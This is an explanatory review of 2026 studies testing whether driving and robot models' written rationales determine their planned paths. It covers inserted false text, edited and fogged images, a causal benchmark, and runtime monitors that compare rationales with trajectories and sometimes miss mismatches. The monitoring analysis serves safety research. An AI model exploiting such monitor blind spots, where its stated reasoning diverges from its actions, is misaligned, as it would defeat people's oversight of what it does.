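In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model that writes a short text about the objects in front of it before each group of ten actions. In four sets of simulated tabletop tasks, they replaced the objects named in this text with others, so that a plan to turn on the stove became a plan to turn on a cream cheese box.

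The false text reduced success by 19.3 percentage points in the Goal set, where ten tasks share one scene and only language determines which task the robot should do. Success fell by 6.2 points where language selected one of two identical bowls, by 3.2 points where it selected the item to put in a basket, and by 4.7 points in a set of longer tasks where the scene mostly determined the task.

Trinh and colleagues also corrupted the instruction, which reduced success in the Goal set from 97.3% to 11.5%. When they inserted the text that the model would have written for the correct instruction, success rose to 59.3%, with improvement on all ten tasks. They had predicted that the correct text would bring the robot within 5 to 15 points of its normal success, but it remained 38 points below.

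Their control is weaker than the one in the driving studies. They re-inserted the model's own text at a single moment, and the first action changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of its largest movement component. The inserted text also had duplicate start and end markers. These contain no information about the goal, so they can't explain why the robot returned to the right task, but they could have affected the size of the recovery.

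The pattern matches the yellow-light example, where text can affect the path most when the images leave the decision open. It also matches Alpamayo 1.5's behaviour with the pedestrian at the kerb and the car filling the lane. Most ordinary driving resembles the robot's longer tasks, because the lane, the signals and the ego history largely determine what to do. The average effect of the text over ordinary recordings, like those of Manalu and colleagues, may therefore be small even for a model that relies on its text at the few moments when several manoeuvres are reasonable. For example, when a parked van blocks the lane, the car can either wait or pull out.

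## Changing the scene, the sensor input or the premise

Some experiments change the model's input and let it write a new rationale and plan a new trajectory, whereas text interventions change the words and keep the images fixed. Researchers have edited objects in the camera images, degraded the images with noise or fog, and added a written premise, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Because the model writes every rationale itself, these experiments avoid the implausible text an experimenter might insert. Some of the changes also resemble what happens to a car on the road.

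Changing the input can also change the reasoning text, so a change in the planned path may come from the input, the text or both. This is why changing the light in the image to green could not distinguish the text-driven model from the image-driven one.

A change in only the text or only the path is more informative. In one example from the object-removal test by Manalu and colleagues, the text changed direction but the path did not. The history-inversion probe by Song and colleagues reversed the path without reversing the text.

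### Removing a pedestrian from real frames

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, edited real camera frames in which a pedestrian stood near the car's path. They removed the pedestrian in one version, and in another they darkened and tinted the image to look like night, which should not change the correct plan. An independent detector still found the pedestrian in 89.9% of the darkened frames but in only 8.5% of the frames after removal. In all six driving models tested, including AutoVLA, Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo, darkening the image moved the plan further on average than removing the pedestrian did.

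The recorded car was stationary in most of the 246 scenes, where staying put is correct, so Yang and colleagues also set the reported speed to 4 and 8 metres per second. They then selected the 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian later walked. The pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre and also gained half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Images from a stationary car paired with a reported speed of 8 metres per second are an odd input, but the models also rarely avoided the pedestrian at the recorded speeds (one case out of 53).

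Yang and colleagues recorded only the paths. Manalu and colleagues found that none of the new rationales cited the removed object. Together, the results suggest that the text responds to objects in the images more reliably than the path does, although the studies used different scenes and edits.

Other image edits do change the planned path. *What Do They See?* (2026) measures how individual objects shift a driving VLA's planned path, using 210 frames from nuScenes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes edits that turn green lights red or add a stop sign or a pedestrian. In its examples, the planned path becomes shorter or includes braking. These examples are successful edits, so they do not show how often a planner responds.

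### Active, dormant and distracting objects

Chembu and colleagues built CausalDriveBench to test whether models can identify which objects in a scene affect the car. Suppose a car approaches an intersection with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right shoulder. The green light is active because it is the reason the car keeps driving. The pedestrian is dormant because the car need not react now but would have to if the pedestrian stepped onto the crossing. The parked car is a distractor because it is visible but could not plausibly affect the moving car.

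In the formal definitions, an object is active if removing it during the past two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no such effect but could start to have one through a single realistic movement within half a second. Every other object is a distractor. A model that only describes what it sees could mention all three kinds of object, so a fluent scene description does not show that the model can tell them apart.

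The questions follow computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which ranks questions by how much causal knowledge they require. At the lowest of four levels, the model identifies which object constrains the car. The next level concerns association, or what tends to occur together. Intervention questions ask what would change if the light turned red. Counterfactual questions ask whether the car, which drove on, would still have done so if the light had been red.

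Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, used nuScenes images, maps and positions to draft a graph of causes for each scene. Human reviewers then corrected 46% of the 3,189 graphs, mostly by changing an object's causal status. Two annotators worked independently on 50 samples. Their agreement on causal status was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.63 when they separated dormant objects from the rest. The pipeline generated 7,285 questions from 815 selected moments, and an audit of 365 of the questions found three wrong answers.

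### Scores on the questions

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. The best, the general model Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, just ahead of the driving model ImpromptuVLA at 69.3%. Chance is 45.8%, because 83.3% of the questions have two possible answers and 16.7% have four:

0.833 × 50% + 0.167 × 25% ≈ 45.8%.

WiseAD, Alpamayo 1.5, SimLingo and OmniDrive's model all scored below that.

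A model that guesses in the right format would score about 46%, so ignorance alone cannot explain a score below chance. One cause is format, because the benchmark counts any answer that the software cannot read as wrong. ORION got 68.7% of the yes-or-no questions right but none of the multiple-choice questions. Chembu and colleagues attribute the multiple-choice result to unreadable output.

Another cause may be a tendency to agree. One type of question asks whether a conspicuous distractor explains the car's behaviour, and the correct answer is "no". Alpamayo 1.5 answered correctly 16.7% of the time and SimLingo 14.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Unreadable output doesn't explain this, because the same models scored 66.4% and 72.5% on another yes-or-no type. Chembu and colleagues attribute the scores on that other type to a bias towards "no", but a bias towards "yes" fits both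 results better. ORION shows the opposite pattern, with 94.1% on the distractor questions and 12.1% on the other type. Different default answers may therefore explain part of the gap between the weakest and strongest models.

Training a general model to drive seems to weaken this ability. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2, which Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent model, while OpenREAD scored only 2.3 points below its parent, Qwen3-VL-8B. They suspect the larger drop comes from NVIDIA's reward for agreement between reasoning and path, which might penalise correct explanations of unusual situations. They compared three reward designs but did not retrain any model with a different reward, so this remains a hypothesis.

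Two language models also graded the reasoning that accompanied the answers, scoring each of four qualities from 0 to 2. Every model tested scored lowest on awareness of conditions, such as recognising that an object matters only if it moves, and the average score for this quality was 0.54. ORION answered more questions correctly than the average model but had the lowest reasoning score, at 0.19.

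### Paths under a written premise

For 1,000 questions whose answer implies that the car should drive differently, CausalDriveBench also supplies a reference path. The model has to answer the question and plan a path under the changed premise. In one example, the car is turning left at 3.99 metres per second, and the changed premise is that a person steps off the far kerb onto the crossing.

The table compares the 13 models. Path errors are ADE in metres over three seconds. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the premise left the path essentially unchanged, out of either all 1,000 tasks or only those with a usable output.

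| Model | Correct answers | Error, recorded scene | Error, forward-looking premise | Path unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 1.79 | 3.46 | – |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 | 5.69 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 66.0% | 3.68 | 5.76 | 24.5% |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 | 4.34 | 42.9% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B (general) | 62.9% | 7.71 | 4.81 | 22.2% |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 | 7.88 | 98.7% |
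| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 | 2.90 | 42.0% |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 | 4.30 | 89.0% |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 5.43 | 4.53 | – |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 | 1.97 | 17.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 | 2.70 | 34.0% |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 | 5.07 | 80.4% |
| OmniDrive's model | 24.1% | 5.39 | 4.51 | 46.7% |

Across the models, the correlation between correct answers and path error in the recorded scene is −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and motor planning are decoupled, but thirteen models are too few to support that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a fairly strong link in either direction remains possible. Chembu and colleagues also say that models with a dedicated path decoder are far more accurate than those that write coordinates as text, and this difference could hide a link between understanding and driving.

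Even a precisely estimated correlation of zero would reveal little about whether a model's actions depend on its text. It would mean that models which answer more questions correctly do not plan better paths, but a model could take every manoeuvre from its text and still do badly on questions about hypothetical pedestrians.

The responses to the changed premise come closer to testing dependence. ORION's path was essentially unchanged in 98.7% of tasks. WiseAD's path changed meaningfully in the prescribed direction in 48.7% of tasks, the best result, compared with 20.1% for UniDrive-VLA, the next best, and 16.8% for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1.5 also gave the wrong yes-or-no answer in 57.4% of tasks.

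The premise exists only as words in the prompt, so the model has to plan as though someone were on a crossing that its cameras show to be empty. A car that ignores a hypothetical pedestrian and relies on its cameras may be behaving well. Chembu and colleagues argue that the premise enters through the same channel as the rationale, but the premise is part of the input *x*, whereas the rationale *c* is text that the model generates. A driving path that ignores the premise could still depend on the rationale. The published prompt for Alpamayo 1.5 also asks for positions written as text, although the model's usual driving path comes from the separate action expert.

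### Reference paths that no one drove

Nobody can record what the driver would have done if the light had been red, so Chembu and colleagues synthesised the reference paths. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each path as a series of positions half a second apart, and software rejected any path that hit another road user, left the lanes or changed speed too abruptly. A final audit removed 177 of 1,177 paths for collisions or for leaving the drivable area.

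A reference path is one of several acceptable responses. The software limits changes in speed to 1.5 metres per second per half second, a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. A reference car that brakes at this limit from 10 metres per second travels 16.5 metres in three seconds. A model that brakes twice as hard stops after 8.3 metres, and the benchmark records an 8.2-metre error at the last position, though stopping sooner may be safer. Steering around an obstacle when the reference brakes would also count as an error.

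In 791 of the 1,000 tasks, the model must predict what the car's path would have been from 1.5 seconds ago under a different history, while the images show what really happened. Driving models never do this in normal use, and Chembu and colleagues call it a stress test.

The shorter period could by itself explain why six models had much smaller errors on the backward-looking task than in the recorded scene. Chembu and colleagues infer from the smaller errors that five of the six fall back on short, generic paths. A model whose speed is always wrong by 2 metres per second has an average error of 3.5 metres over six positions up to three seconds, and 2 metres over three positions up to 1.5 seconds. The ratio of the shorter-period error to the longer-period error is 0.57, and the six models' ratios lie between 0.46 and 0.62.

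Their category of wildly swerving planners has a similar weakness. It includes models whose error is much larger under the forward-looking premise than in the recorded scene. A model that plans the recorded path accurately and ignores the premise would also qualify, because the reference path moves away from the recorded one. RecogDrive's error rose 3.6-fold, yet 89% of its paths did not change. The share of unchanged paths is therefore better evidence than the error ratios of whether a model responds to the premise.

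### Hiding the images and replacing the rationale

Chembu and colleagues also ran a text intervention with some inputs hidden. They used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They tested two driving VLAs, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Cosmos-Reason2-8B. They inserted five rationales, one at a time, which called for acceleration, a left turn, a right turn, an emergency stop at a red light, and caution because of a pedestrian. They hid the images, the ego history or both with attention masking, which stops the network from reading selected tokens.

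None of the five rationales visibly changed any model's path when the images were available. OpenREAD's paths began to diverge when its images were hidden, and diverged widely when its ego history was hidden too. This is consistent with text mattering only when better information is missing. The general models produced degenerate paths without images. When Chembu and colleagues removed the rationale instead, Alpamayo 1.5's path hardly changed as long as it had images and history.

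Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed together when the text changed, even with both images and ego history hidden. Text was then almost the only informative input left, so the lack of any response is surprising, especially since two other groups found that this model responds to false text. The action expert may be unable to use text without the rest of its usual input, or the inserted text may not have reached it. One scene is not enough to determine the cause.

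The results with images are easier to reconcile. Chembu and colleagues summarise their probe's results by whether the plotted paths fan out, and shifts of under 0.4 metres, like those Nguyen and colleagues measured in single plans, barely show on a path tens of metres long. Chembu and colleagues limit their conclusion in the main text to the four models and one scene they tested, but in the appendix they extend it to current driving VLAs in general, which the probe cannot support.

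### Noise, darkness and fog

Sensor degradation is a more natural change than a hypothetical premise, because cars drive in fog and darkness. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios. They ran the model on the clean images and under eight perturbations: random pixel noise at four strengths (standard deviations of 10, 30, 50 and 70), darkening to 40%, brightening to 160%, light synthetic fog, and dense synthetic fog with a visibility of about 100 metres.

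This gave 15,968 pairs of clean and degraded runs. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted the rationale as changed if even one word differed. On average, the trajectories differed by 4.1 metres in the 10,525 pairs where the rationale stayed identical and by 21.8 metres in the 5,443 where it changed.

These distances are not distances on the road. Priyadershi and Frtunikj combine the displacements of all 64 positions into one number,

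deviation = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₆₄²),

so if every position moves by the same distance, the result is eight times that distance. A deviation of 21.8 metres then means that each position moved 2.7 metres, and 4.1 metres means about half a metre. They count any deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed. By their own formula, it can mean that the path moved by about 60 centimetres.

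A plan can also change without getting worse. Alpamayo-R1's average error against the recorded path was 2.00 metres with clean images and 2.30 metres under the strongest noise. Darkening the images changed 39.0% of the rationales and moved 51.7% of the plans by more than the 5-metre threshold, but average error rose by only 0.05 metres, which was not statistically significant.

Most of the changed rationales were more than rewordings, and across all conditions 98.9% of them had a different action word or object. In one case, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" became a statement that nothing needed attention. The model wrote that the lane was clear with the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted, so a reader could not have recognised the bad text by its tone.

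Priyadershi and Frtunikj also limited the model's output to a single token, so it could not write a rationale. Its error was lower with the rationale in every condition, by 11.8% on average, which suggests that generating the text improves the planned path. But the model normally writes a sentence before it plans, so the single-token limit puts it outside its usual conditions. They acknowledge that they did not test dummy text of the same length, which would have shown whether the words mattered or only the extra tokens.

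### Why 0.99 and 0.53 differ

Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that changes in the rationale and changes in the path have a correlation of 0.53 across individual runs and 0.99 across the eight perturbation types. They calculate the higher figure from two values for each type, the share of rationales that changed and the average path deviation.

The average change in the text and the average change in the plan can rise together across conditions even if the text doesn't help a monitor judge an individual scene. Suppose that light fog changes the text in 20 of 100 scenes and the plan in 20, while heavy noise changes the text in 50 and the plan in 70. Suppose also that the two changes are unrelated within each condition. In light fog, the plan would then change in 4 of the 20 scenes with changed text and in 16 of the 80 with unchanged text. Both rates are 20%, so a monitor couldn't use a change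 in the text to tell which plans had changed. Both averages still rise from fog to noise because worse images affect both outputs.

The real data are better than this invented case, since the correlation within each perturbation type lies between 0.38 and 0.64. But a correlation of 0.53 means that whether the text changed accounts for only about 28% of the variation in deviation. The correlation is weakest under the strongest noise, where the average deviation was 8.6 metres even when the text stayed identical.

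### The text as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose a runtime monitor that raises an alarm whenever the text changes. The table shows their results converted to counts per 1,000 scenes, where "moved" means a deviation of more than 5 metres.

| | Mildest noise | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that moved | 188 | 706 |
| Moved plans with an alarm | 148 | 447 |
| Moved plans without an alarm | 40 | 259 |
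| False alarms | 33 | 80 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 82% | 85% |
| Share that random alarms would get right | 19% | 71% |

Under mild noise, the alarm finds nearly four in five of the plans that moved and is right far more often than chance. Under the strongest noise, it misses more than a third. Priyadershi and Frtunikj stress that the monitor's alarms are reliable, but the alarms add least when the camera input is worst, because most plans move under strong noise and even random alarms would usually be right.

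This alarm requires a clean copy of the same image, which a car in fog does not have, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge. They suggest one substitute, which is to compare the rationales of consecutive frames and look for a sudden change in meaning that no change in the scene explains. This might catch glare hitting the camera, but it would miss fog that thickens slowly, or a model that writes "the road is clear" in every frame of a long foggy drive. The monitor would also need another source of information about whether the scene had changed, and if that source is reliable, it may detect the danger without the text.

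Priyadershi and Frtunikj rejected a similarity score for comparing meaning in their main analysis because it rated "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" above 0.85, where 1 means identical. A monitor that uses such a score to compare the reasoning text of consecutive frames could miss a change from one statement to the other. Exact matching would catch the change but would also react to every harmless rewording.

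The second substitute is a small classifier that predicts from one rationale's internal vectors whether the path would deviate. Those vectors may contain information about image quality that the words do not. If so, the alarm would depend mostly on the network's internal state and little on the sentence a person can read.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also mention adding perturbations while the car is driving. A monitor could add mild noise to the current image and check whether the text changes, which requires no clean copy. This would measure how fragile the model's output is near the current input, so a model whose output is wrong but stable in fog would pass. Mild noise caused false alarms for 4.1% of the plans that had not moved. With one independent check per second, that is a false alarm about every 24 seconds. Each run of the model also took 8 to 15 seconds on the hardware they used.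 Monitors that compare the text with the planned path also need no clean copy, but they test consistency, not fragility.

### A shared cause

Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link between text and path "correlational rather than causal", since both outputs may draw on the same internal representation. For example, if fog hides the car in front, the image-driven model stops mentioning that car and stops slowing for it. The text and path change together, and do so more often in worse fog, although neither affects the other.

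Part of the association may come from the software. Alpamayo-R1 starts each path from random noise, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run. If the program uses one sequence of random numbers to choose the words and then to draw the noise, a longer or shorter rationale would change the noise, and that alone could move the path.

Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, changed a different input in the same model family and found a much weaker association between the reasoning and the car's path. They kept the images the same but added random capitals, scrambled words and typing errors to the written input of Alpamayo 1 (the published version of Alpamayo-R1) and Alpamayo 1.5. In a closed-loop test on 50 clips, these corruptions changed the meaning of the reasoning in up to 62% of runs and pushed the car off its expected path in up to 72%, but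 the two effects were only weakly correlated. The path often stayed the same when the reasoning changed, and it sometimes changed greatly when the reasoning hardly did.

If the text determined the path, the path should change with the text regardless of what altered the text. The link between them is clear when the images are degraded but weak when the instruction is. This suggests that much of the link comes from the images, which affect both the text and the path. The comparison is imperfect because Teymoorianfard and colleagues scored changes in meaning rather than exact wording, and measured additional error against the recorded drive rather than distance from the path planned from unaltered inputs.

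A crossed experiment would show whether fog changes the path directly or through the rationale. An experimenter would pair the foggy image with the rationale that the model wrote for the clear image and decode the path again, using the same starting noise in every run. If the path returned to the one planned in clear weather, the fog had acted through the text. If it still matched the path planned in fog, the fog had acted directly, and the changed rationale was just another effect of the fog.

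## Checking the text against the road and the planned path

Researchers can also compare the text a model wrote with the scene and with the path the model planned, without changing the model or its input. This tests whether the text is grounded in the scene and consistent with the path, but not whether the path depends on the text. In the simulator study by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, ORION's path agreed with its text more often than the Alpamayo models' paths agreed with theirs, yet it didn't follow changes in the text's meaning. The comparison has a practical advantage over text interventions, because a runtime monitor could make it in a moving car from outputs the car already produces.

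Yu and colleagues built monitors of this kind for Alpamayo 1.5. They treat the rationale as a specification of what the path should do and test the path against it. A path that followed a mistaken rationale would pass this test, so they had people judge whether the rationales were right before testing any monitor.

### When a rationale can serve as a specification

Yu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator on scenes that NVIDIA reconstructed from real drives. They saved 150 rationale-trajectory pairs as the DriveAlignBench dataset. They chose scenes to cover 40 categories, then favoured runs where the model made decisions the dataset still lacked. Rare manoeuvres are therefore probably more common in the dataset than on the road, and its failure rates are not estimates of how often Alpamayo 1.5 fails in ordinary driving.

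Two of the researchers judged the rationales from the video up to the moment of planning, without using the trajectory. They called a rationale reliable only if it met three conditions:

- Grounding: the images support every fact that the rationale uses to justify the manoeuvre.
- Safety: the manoeuvre would not cause a collision, endanger others, take the car off the road or break a safety-related traffic law.
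- Coherence: the facts plausibly justify the manoeuvre.

Of the 150 rationales, 100 met all three conditions. Of the other 50, 43 failed on grounding, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were incoherent, with 6 failing on two counts. In one case, the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. In another, it proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposing lane.

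Under the grounding condition, the annotators also rejected claims that the images could not confirm, such as a statement that the car in front was slower when its relative motion was unclear. Some of the 43 failures may therefore be unsupported claims that happened to be true.

Reliability varied widely with what the model was trying to do. A rationale can appear in several rows of this table.

| Content of the rationale | Reliable |
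|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Holding a set speed | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Following the vehicle in front | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Searching for a gap | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Reason concerns lanes or lane markings | 44 of 82 (54%) |
| Reason concerns the route | 11 of 25 (44%) |

The model does well when the reason for a manoeuvre is a single visible thing, such as the car ahead, but badly when it has to work out where a lane leads or whether a gap is large enough. The camera input may explain part of this. According to NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 1.5, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the default cameras face forwards and to the sides, and the images cover only 0.4 seconds. Whether a lane change is safe often depends on a car approaching from behind, which these images may not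 show.

Lane changes, yielding and overtaking are also situations where several manoeuvres are reasonable. A path is most likely to depend on the text when the images leave the decision open. If that holds for Alpamayo 1.5, its text most influences the path in the situations where the text is least reliable.

### Why a curve looks like a lane change

A program that compares a rationale with a planned path has to match words such as "keep lane" to a list of positions. Each position is given in metres ahead of the car and metres to the side, relative to the car's location and heading at the moment of planning. The positions don't show where the lane is, so following a bend can look like moving sideways. The earlier test of stated directions had the same problem.

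In one pair from the dataset, the reasoning text from Alpamayo 1.5 described a nudge to the left because of a trash bin in the car's lane. The path matched this description. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved 1.5 metres left, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The raw coordinates appear to contradict the text because the lane curved roughly 8.1 metres to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading.

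### Three monitors

Yu and colleagues built three monitors that give progressively more information to the comparison.

The label-matching monitor converts the rationale and the trajectory into actions from a fixed list. It searches the rationale for about 200 phrases, each linked to an action such as stopping or nudging left. It then divides the trajectory into segments and labels them by applying thresholds to speed, acceleration and curvature. It counts the two as consistent only if every action in the rationale also appears in the trajectory, in the same order. The method is fast and easy to inspect, but it fails when the model uses a phrase that isn't in the dictionary or when a gentle manoeuvre falls just short of a threshold.

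The waypoint monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, usually a language model. The judge receives the rationale and the path's position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration at 0.8-second intervals. It scores their agreement from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement), and the monitor raises an alarm at 1 or 2. A language model can recognise that "merge right" and "move over to the right lane" mean the same thing, but it has to guess how much of the sideways movement comes from following the road.

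The lane-aware monitor gives the judge the missing geometry. It takes lane centre lines from a detailed map and lists the routes that the car could follow from its current position. It then selects the route that lies closest to the planned path,

route = the *j* that minimises Σₖ *e*ₖ,ⱼ²,

where *e*ₖ,ⱼ is the sideways distance between the planned position *k* and the centre of route *j*. The judge receives the waypoint data as before, plus the car's progress along the route, its offset from the lane centre at each point, and how much the path and the road each turn.

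Choosing the route from the path itself could hide a mismatch between the text and the path. If the model wrote that it would stay on the main road but the path drifted into an exit lane, the monitor might compare the path with the exit lane and find only small offsets. The difference in turning could still reveal a sharp wrong turn, but a wrong turn at a gentle fork would be harder to detect. The map also came from the simulator, while a car on the road would need an accurate, current map, which is hard to guarantee at a construction site.

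### How well the monitors match human judgement

Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on the 100 reliable rationales. Annotators had found that the path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 pairs and contradicted it, left it out or materially departed from it in 26. A monitor's hits are the inconsistent pairs that it flags, its misses are the ones it does not, and its false alarms are consistent pairs that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

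F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

They used four judges: Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open one; Claude Opus 5.5, a proprietary model; and Jev 1.14, which returns a probability for each possible score instead of text. They ran each judge three times, and the table shows the run with the median F1.

| Monitor | Judge | Hits (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
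|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | None | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Waypoint | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Waypoint | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Waypoint | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Waypoint | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

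Adding lane geometry raised F1 for every judge, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, mostly by reducing false alarms. Across the four judges, the lane-aware monitor corrected false alarms on 21 different pairs. In 16 of these, the car's sideways movement relative to the lane differed by at least a metre from its sideways movement relative to its initial heading. Yu and colleagues also changed the judge's scoring instructions and examples to suit the new data, which may account for some of the gain.

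Label matching scored lower than a monitor that raised an alarm for every pair, which would score 2 × 26 / (2 × 26 + 74) = 0.41. Yu and colleagues modelled label matching on the procedure that NVIDIA describes in *Alpamayo-R1* for rewarding agreement between text and path during training. The model card for Alpamayo 1.5 reports that reinforcement learning improved consistency by 37%, though it still contains an editorial note to update the figure for the 10-billion-parameter model. If NVIDIA's score behaves like the reconstruction, a gain in that score may correspond poorly to what people would call consistency. Yu and colleagues caution that their version may differ from the original.

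Some errors persist even with lane geometry. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a stop because the car was still moving at 0.02 to 0.06 metres per second. It also flagged a rationale about keeping distance from a slow vehicle because the car sped up from 9.26 to 10.21 metres per second, although the annotators considered the path consistent and safe. The judge had no data on the vehicle in front and could only infer the gap from the car's own speed. Following another vehicle is one of the most common decisions in the dataset, so this affects many pairs.

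The more accurate monitors are also slower. Alpamayo 1.5 plans ten times a second in this setup. The label-matching monitor takes 2 milliseconds, but the lane-aware monitor takes a median of 3.75 seconds with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 30.5 seconds with Qwen3.5-4B. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 56 metres in 3.75 seconds. Jev 1.14 needs about 0.1 seconds, but it had the lowest F1 of the lane-aware judges. Yu and colleagues did not time Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge.

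Developers can reduce false alarms, but the monitor then misses more inconsistencies. When it raised an alarm only after two consecutive inconsistent plans, the share of correct alarms with Qwen3.5-4B rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of inconsistent pairs it caught fell from 88% to 60%. When alarms were instead limited to a score of 1, the lane-aware alarms were 77% to 88% correct, depending on the judge, but caught only 27% to 42% of the inconsistent pairs.

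### Inconsistent paths and unsafe paths

A mismatch between text and path is not necessarily dangerous. If the model writes that it will change lanes and the car stays in its lane, usually nobody is at risk. The annotators therefore also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car followed it, regardless of the text. For the 100 reliable rationales, the two judgements combine as follows.

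| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the rationale | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Consistent with the rationale | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

On these figures, a perfect consistency check would flag exactly the 26 inconsistent paths. As a safety alarm, it would catch 7 of the 9 unsafe paths (78%) and raise false alarms on 19 of the 91 safe ones (21%). Only 7 of its 26 alarms (27%) would concern an unsafe path. Improving the judge could not change these numbers, because they depend on how often inconsistency and danger occur together.

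Inconsistency is still informative, because inconsistent paths were unsafe 27% of the time and consistent ones 3% of the time. If inconsistency and safety were unrelated, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 datasets (Fisher's exact test). But the size of the effect is uncertain because there are only nine unsafe paths. Of these, 78% were inconsistent, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 97%.

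The annotators had already excluded rationales that proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, so a path that is unsafe but consistent with its text must carry out an acceptable manoeuvre badly. For example, a car could slow for a pedestrian, as its text states, but do so too late. The text does not specify how hard to brake, so comparing it with the path's positions will rarely catch this error, which explains the two misses.

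The table also omits the 50 unreliable rationales, which accompanied another 8 unsafe paths. An ideal monitor that flagged these rationales too would flag 76 of the 150 pairs, including 15 of the 17 with unsafe paths and 61 of the 133 with safe ones (46%). Yu and colleagues did not build such a monitor. People identified the unreliable rationales, and the paper lists automatic screening of reliability as future work.

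The real lane-aware monitors came close to the perfect check. With every judge, they flagged all 7 unsafe paths that were inconsistent and raised 18 to 38 false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 raised 18, one fewer than the perfect check, because it missed five harmless inconsistencies and wrongly flagged four consistent paths.

Yu and colleagues also tried monitors that do not use the text. SelfOracle raises an alarm when camera images differ from its training images, and its better version caught 3 of the 9 unsafe paths with 16 false alarms. A two-second following-distance rule caught 4 with 33 false alarms. The text-based monitors did better, but Yu and colleagues call the other two simple reference points. AlpaSim does not provide the traffic light states and physical boundaries that stronger monitors need, so the comparison does not show that the text adds anything to a good independent safety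 check.

### Hazardous scenes

To obtain more unsafe paths, Yu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 on 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and selected cases with a reliable rationale and an unsafe path. Fifteen cases remained after a second annotator's review, and in 10 of them the path was inconsistent with the rationale. A perfect consistency check would therefore catch two-thirds of these unsafe paths, slightly less than the 78% in the main dataset. The judge-based monitors flagged 6 to 9 of the 10 inconsistent paths, and lane geometry gave no clear advantage.

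This set contains no safe paths, so it cannot be used to measure a false-alarm rate. It also excludes every case in which the model missed the hazard and wrote something false, because such a rationale would be unreliable. It therefore does not show how often the text is right in dangerous situations.

Studies that insert hazards into driving scenes disagree on that question. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) attributes the failures of Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor Alpamayo 2 mainly to the step between the language model and the action expert, not to perception or reasoning, and a consistency monitor is suited to that kind of failure. But when Foutter and colleagues used an image model to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote an appropriate response in only 16.9% of them. If the model does not mention the hazard, a monitor that compares its text with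 its path has no mismatch to detect. The two studies used different hazards, and Foutter and colleagues relied on Gemini to judge responses to unfamiliar AI-generated images, so neither result gives a reliable rate.

### How far the annotators agree

The human labels behind all these figures are less certain than they appear in the tables. After a joint calibration on 20 pairs, one annotator labelled the rest of DriveAlignBench, and a second independently labelled only 10 of those pairs. They agreed on reliability in 9 of the 10 and on consistency and safety in all 10, but even perfect agreement on 10 pairs is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. On the harder cases from the hazardous scenes, the two agreed on reliability in 13 of 19, on consistency in 14 of 18 and on safety in 17 of 18.

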